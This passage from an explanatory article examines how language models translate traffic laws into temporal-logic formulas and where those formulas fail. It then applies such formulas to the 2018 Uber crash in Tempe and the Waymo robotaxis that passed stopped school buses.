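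A translation counted as correct if it used the right predicates and had the same meaning as the researchers' own formula, even if it was written differently. A wrong operator, connective, predicate or order of arguments made it incorrect. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 72.91% right with the step-by-step examples and 43.75% without the steps. All the published percentages fit a total of 48 rules, presumably the 50 minus the two used as examples, so the better result is 35 out of 48.

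None of GPT-4's translations broke the grammar of the logic. Most of its mistakes were wrong connectives, such as "and" for "or", and wrong predicates were the next most common. A parser can therefore accept a formula that expresses a different rule from the one intended. In our example, A, B and C are all well formed.

The 35 correct translations also depended on decisions that people had already made. German law allows drivers to go only as fast as lets them keep constant control of the vehicle. The researchers replaced this with a speed below a set maximum before the model saw it, so the model never had to decide what "control" means. Nor is the reference formula always right. One rule in the test set defines passing a stop line: the line is in front of the car now and no longer in front at the next step. The reference formula has its arrow the wrong way round,

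$$\textit{cross} \rightarrow (\textit{inFront} \wedge \bigcirc\neg\textit{inFront})$$

so a car can drive over the line without *cross* ever becoming true. With that definition, C would accept every drive in the table above.

*TR2MTL* is now history as far as the models go. The gap between grammar and meaning has outlasted them, though its size depends on the test:

- *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly when it had no examples. In one error, it required an output to be set at the very instant a mode began. The equivalent for a stop sign is □(*arrive* → *stopped*), under which the car must already be standing still 15 m from the line.
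- *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system whose formulas were well formed in 93.7% of cases but equivalent to the intended formula in only 27.8%. The older general models it was compared with, such as GPT-4o, did worse on both counts.
- *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) finds current models accurate enough to be of practical use with only a few examples. Length was a poor guide to difficulty. All the models were perfect on one requirement with many propositions that people had rated hard, because its structure matched that of LTL.

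The figures for *NeuroNL2LTL* also show that automatic checks miss many wrong formulas. A program can test whether a formula is well formed, whether any trace satisfies it, and whether it is more than trivially true. Of all outputs, 86.2% passed all three tests, so at least 58% passed and were still wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a model checker given a wrong formula can report "no violation" for an unsafe plan. According to the survey, no study has brought the rate of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks.

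### How NeuroSTAR uses disagreement

*NeuroSTAR*, the system behind the Virginia formulas in the first section, compares several translations of the same English text to find where they differ. Two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each propose two formulas, one generated with little randomness and one with a lot. A program turns every formula into an automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. By subtracting one automaton from another, it finds traces that one formula accepts and the other rejects. With B and C as candidates, it could find the trace in which the car stops 30 m too early.

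Kimi K2.5 then judges whether each trace complies with the English text, and the models use the verdicts to revise their formulas. The loop ends when at least three candidates need few corrections and two of them nearly agree. It also ends if all the candidates are equivalent, even if they are all wrong. Since Kimi both writes formulas and judges traces, a misreading of the text could affect both steps.

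On benchmarks with a reference formula, a translation counts as correct if it accepts exactly the same traces as the reference. The researchers first had to repair the benchmarks. In one of them, 76% of the test questions also appeared in the training data. Others contained sentences with two reasonable readings. "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" doesn't settle whether a robot may pass through B on the way to A. The table compares the loop with the same models given only five worked examples:

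| Benchmark | Examples only | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| SynthNL | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| SpecNL | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| LangNL | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| ConfoNL, ambiguous sentences removed | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| SynthNL, ambiguous sentences removed | 97.4% | 100% |

The loop adds at most 5.4 points of accuracy. Removing the ambiguous sentences from SynthNL adds about 21 points without any loop, so unclear English affects accuracy on that benchmark more than the choice of method does.

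Laws are much harder to translate into formulas than the sentences in ConfoNL. Those sentences average nine words, while the sections of Virginia's driving code average 273. All four formulas for a text had the same meaning for 86.7% of the ConfoNL sentences but only 25% of the Virginia sections.

The 83.9% reported for the Virginia code is a weaker measure than accuracy, because most of that code has no reference formulas. For each formula, the researchers took one of the shortest traces that violate it, and two people judged whether that trace also breaks the law, with a third settling disagreements. They found that it did for 89 of 106 sections.

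This check can catch a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that permits something illegal. B would pass because, in the shortest drive that violates it, a car crosses the line without having stopped, which is plainly illegal. Nobody would look at the illegal drives that B accepts.

The vocabulary limits the Virginia formulas further. Another language model had written a list of 352 propositions for the whole code, and when the list has no term for a distance or speed, the formula often omits that quantity. The section on aggressive driving lists speeding, following too closely and other offences, but its formula is just □¬*aggressiveDriving*. That is correct in a sense, but a monitor can't check it until someone defines the proposition.

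### Asking people about drives

People may do better if they judge single drives instead of formulas. In an earlier study of LTL that Siu and colleagues reanalysed, students and researchers who knew the logic judged whether a single trace satisfied a formula. They did better than the capture-the-flag players, but they also had training and only two answers to choose from.

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called PICK. A language model proposes several formulas, and PICK shows the user short traces on which they differ. The user accepts or rejects each trace without having to read the formulas. PICK eliminates a candidate after two votes against it, and a candidate needs at least one vote in favour to win.

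Suppose the candidates are A, B and C, and the user rejects the three drives in the first table. The early stop counts against A and B. Rolling through the second sign counts against B again, which removes it, and the missed sign removes A. Only C is left, but it has no vote in its favour, so the tool has to show a proper stop, which the user accepts. If the language model had proposed only A and B, no candidate would be left, and the user would know something was wrong.

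In experiments by Prasad and colleagues, novices using PICK did as well on LTL as trained participants. A similar tool, ARTEMIS (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026), picks traces that rule out as many candidate formulas as possible at each step. On five sets of real safety-critical requirements, its translations were 1.57 times as accurate as those of earlier methods, and users had far less to check.

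Examples help specialists as well, as Reimann and colleagues found when the example generator described earlier exposed mistakes in their own ISO 34502 formulas.

Such tools need traces that a person can understand quickly, which is easier for a stop sign than for a 273-word statute. They also show only the differences between the candidates. If every candidate starts from *seen*, as A does, they all accept a car that drives past a sign its network has missed, and the tool never shows the user that drive.

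## Two failures to stop: Tempe in 2018 and robotaxis passing school buses

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's log in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in enough detail to evaluate temporal-logic formulas on it. Uber changed the relevant parts of the software before returning to public roads in December 2018.

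### The last six seconds

Uber's system classified detected objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other", and predicted each object's path from its class and earlier positions. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a lane would probably follow that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored that object's earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

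| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
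| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk and to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. Each time the label changed, the system also discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and it classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for emergencies, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During the pause, the system checked the hazard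 and the human operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her.

After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for hard braking to do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car moving at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

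### One drive, two verdicts

Neither of the following formulas comes from Uber or the NTSB. They are reconstructions of what an engineer might have written, with a deadline of one second:

$$\text{Pedestrian rule:}\quad \Box(\uparrow\!\textit{pedestrian} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,1]}\,\textit{brake})$$

$$\text{Path rule:}\quad \Box(\uparrow\!\textit{inPath} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,1]}\,\textit{brake})$$

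*pedestrian* is true when the system labels an object a pedestrian. *inPath* is true when the system places an object of any class at least partly in the car's path. *brake* means a deceleration of at least 4 m/s².

The fatal drive satisfies the pedestrian rule vacuously, because the rule's trigger never occurs. The drive violates the path rule, whose trigger occurs 1.5 seconds before impact. Judging by the logged speeds, the car decelerates at no more than about 1.2 m/s² over the next second, which gives a robustness of roughly −2.8.

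The threshold for *brake* also matters, because the car was already slowing slightly for a right turn on its planned route. If *brake* meant any loss of speed, the path rule would be true as well. A deadline of 2.2 seconds could also make it true, because the operator's braking after the impact would then count as a response if she braked hard enough.

The path rule gives the right verdict, but too late to help. Under Uber's limits, a car at 44.6 mph needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. The path rule's trigger came after that point. To be useful, the formula needs an earlier event, such as a person on a collision course, established by something other than the system's own path prediction:

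| Event that starts the clock | When it occurs | Verdict | When the verdict is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System labels an object a pedestrian | never | true | end of the drive |
| System places an object in the car's path | 1.5 s before impact | false | 0.5 s before impact |
| A person is on a collision course | at least 4.5 s before impact | false | at least 3.5 s before impact |

The 4.5 seconds come from a simulation that Uber ran after the crash. Its revised software recognised the pedestrian and her course at that point, 88 m away, and would have stopped the car in time. For the original software, an evaluator would have to take the event that starts the clock from a simulator or an outside recording. The clock could start even earlier, when the system first detects any object, but then the car would have to brake for every vehicle in the next lane.

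### Would a formula have exposed the delay?

A defender of explicit formulas could reply that Uber would have found the one-second pause in testing if it had written down a deadline. This reply is also a reconstruction, based on the repairs that the NTSB lists. The pause delays hard braking until at least one second after the system recognises an emergency, so the design would violate a half-second deadline in every emergency, whatever the network detects. An engineer can work this out from the design documents without a test drive. The braking deadline and the slow network in the section on Readle conflict in the same way.

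After the crash, Uber gradually shortened and then removed the pause before emergency braking, testing the effect at each step. It reported no increase in false emergency braking at its new maximum speed of 25 mph. Uber could have run the same tests before the crash, although the result might have been different at 45 mph.

But the pause was no secret to its designers. They had chosen it deliberately and assigned the response to the operator. If the same people had written the formula, it might well have been

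$$\Box\big(\uparrow\!\textit{emergency} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,1]}(\textit{brake} \vee \textit{operatorTakesOver})\big)$$

The design is compatible with this formula as long as the operator is attentive, so tests with attentive operators would have passed. A written deadline helps most when someone outside the design team sets it, or when the team has to justify every exception.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved her. If the car had started to brake harder 1.2 seconds before impact, with the same limit on how fast braking could build up, it would have hit her at roughly 30 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the car would have reached her 0.3 seconds later, at about 22 mph, and the delay might have given her time to get clear.

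Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking for automated driving. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the system would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to move out of its path. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph.

A consistency rule, which needs no true labels, is a stronger argument for formulas than the deadline. Suppose the rule requires an object to keep its class from one moment to the next unless it leaves the view. The log violates this rule 5.2 seconds before impact, when the object's class changes from "vehicle" to "other", and repeatedly after that. The rule would have to match objects by position, because the system treated the pedestrian as a new object after some of the changes. It is unknown how often ordinary drives would violate it,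 so the rule is better suited to finding faults in testing than to triggering the brakes.

### The school-bus rule

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Texas drivers must stop for a bus with its lights flashing and its arm out, and may not proceed until the bus moves again. There is an exception for physically divided highways, as the law firm Reyes explains. With W for the weak "until", the rule fits on one line:

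$$\Box\big(\uparrow(\textit{bus} \wedge \neg\textit{divided}) \rightarrow (\neg\textit{pass}\ W\ \textit{release})\big)$$

*bus* is true while a school bus is stopped ahead with its signals on, and *pass* is true at the moment the car drives past it. *release* ends the obligation.

In this formula, *release* could mean that the bus moves off or that its signals go out, and a bus may wait for some time between the two. The formula also needs an exception for a car that is too close to stop when the signals come on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, defined the behaviour under investigation more widely than this formula does. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) includes passing a bus that is only preparing to load, for example while its arm is starting to extend.

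These details are minor compared with the trouble that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had with the rule. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email to Waymo from Tanya Topka of NHTSA. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

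### Two rules that clash

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the cause. Waymo's cars yield to school buses, but they also have a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a car stopped for a bus, its software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road while the signals were still on.

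As a reconstruction, the second rule could look like this:

$$\Box\big(\textit{blocking} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,t]}\,\textit{clearRoad}\big)$$

Each rule makes sense by itself, but the car cannot obey both if the only way to clear the road leads past the bus and the bus keeps its signals on for longer than t. The two formulas joined with AND would still pass a satisfiability check, because both can hold on any drive where the car never blocks a bus. To find the conflict, the engineer has to add a description of the situation to the formulas and check whether any behaviour still satisfies them all. Someone has to think of that situation first, or a program has to search for it.

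Waymo's remedy gives the bus rule priority, which amounts to adding a condition:

$$\Box\big((\textit{blocking} \wedge \neg\textit{bus}) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,t]}\,\textit{clearRoad}\big)$$

The rule against blocking already existed when the failures began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes judged that a car was blocking a bus, and the car drove off when it should have stayed stopped. A specification reviewed before the release could therefore have stayed the same while the cars' behaviour changed. The bus formula is useful here because an engineer can check it on simulated bus stops before every release. It is false whenever a car drives off too early, so the check detects the error even if nobody knows its cause. The recall report does not describe what tests Waymo ran.

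The first known case of this behaviour was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

### After the update

According to Government Technology, five of the 19 Austin violations came after an assurance that Waymo gave on 5 November, though some of those cars may not have had the update yet. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend its service in school districts because it considered the fix sufficient. By January 2026, the district had counted about two dozen violations.

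One of these, on 12 January, had a different cause. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a street in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

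The cameras on the bus recorded what actually happened, but a monitor that took the assistant's answer as the value of *bus* would have reported no violation. A monitor that relies on a neural network fails in the same way when the network misses a sign.

In the Atlanta case, the input may have been missing altogether. The car came from a side street on the right of the bus and turned left across its front, near children who were getting off. Waymo told Insurance Journal (2025) that the lights and the stop sign were not visible from that angle. One remedy is to treat unknown signals as active, so that the car may pass a stopped school bus only when it has established that the signals are off:

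$$\Box\big((\textit{stoppedBus} \wedge \neg\textit{knownOff}) \rightarrow \neg\textit{pass}\big)$$

The drawback of a stricter formula is that cars will wait behind parked and broken-down buses until somebody confirms that they may go. The remote assistant handles such cases, so the assistant's accuracy becomes more important.

Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the software update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that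 NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, both for and against the repair. Most of the cases came after the update, but that period was much longer than the roughly two months in which the faulty software was in wide use, so the cars did not necessarily get worse. The months without citations include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A recall query is also not a finding that the repair failed. Still, Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded early in the NTSB's inquiry that the recall had not fully solved the problem, and the January and March cases support him.

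Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, argues in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. People plausibly break the rule often. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But a comparison requires the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered, which NHTSA asked the company to provide. Two dozen violations in 500 encounters would be a rate of about 5%, and in 50,000 encounters about 0.05%. The formula makes no allowance for human error rates, so a car can do better than most drivers and still violate it.

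### Four questions about each failure

A car can fail to stop because a requirement is missing or wrong, because inputs are missing, or because it responds too late. For Waymo, this section judges which of these causes applied from the recall report and the behaviour of its cars, not from its internal specifications.

| | Tempe, 2018 | Waymo's recalled fault, 2025 | Austin, 12 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
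| Was the requirement written? | In part. The design did not consider jaywalkers. | Yes, the cars yielded to buses. | Yes, the car stopped. |
| Was it correct? | No. It allowed a one-second pause and no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable. | Each rule was reasonable alone, but the two clashed. | Apparently. |
| Did perception supply its inputs? | It detected an object, but got the class and the path wrong. | It recognised the bus, but the software misjudged whether the car was in its way. | No. The remote assistant gave a wrong answer. |
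| Did the deadline hold? | No, if the clock starts when the object is in the path. | The cars slowed or stopped, but drove on too early. | The car stopped, but drove on too early. |

A faster computer would not have prevented any of these failures. In the bus cases, the hard part was continuing to wait, which the "until" rule requires and a bounded-response rule does not.

The table also shows why the Tempe system needed more than one repair. With a correct deadline but the same path prediction, the system would have started timing too late, and better path prediction alone would have left the emergency design's pause in place for the next sudden hazard.

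### Outside the formulas

Engineers can write a formula only for a situation they have thought of. On 30 November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The rule for staying stopped for an officer has almost the same form as the school-bus rule, with a hand signal in place of the flashing lights. It is easy to write once someone has thought of the situation, but recognising the gesture is a separate problem.

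The Tempe crash involved a gap of this kind. The software's design left out jaywalkers, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them and trained for them on a closed course.

Rare events are also difficult because even a lot of test driving puts only a loose limit on their rate. Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the same 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. A loop took around 23 minutes on the night of the crash, so the loops add up to nearly 20,000 hours. Even with no deaths in that time, the testing would have shown only that the rate of fatal accidents was below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, with 95% confidence. That is 150 times the human rate of 10⁻⁶ that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use. If a formula had held on all 50,000 loops, the same limit would apply to the rate at which it was violated.

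Some of the decisions behind the Tempe crash concerned how Uber managed its testing rather than the car's behaviour. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber had no safety division and no manager dedicated to assessing the risk of testing on public roads. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, but it reviewed the cabin videos only occasionally, usually after somebody had reported a problem.

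An engineer could write a formula requiring, for example, that the operator never look away from the road for more than two seconds. In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more, so each of the seven would have violated the formula. Such a formula is useful only if the company installs a monitor, decides who receives the alarm and is willing to stop the test. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor whenever the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.
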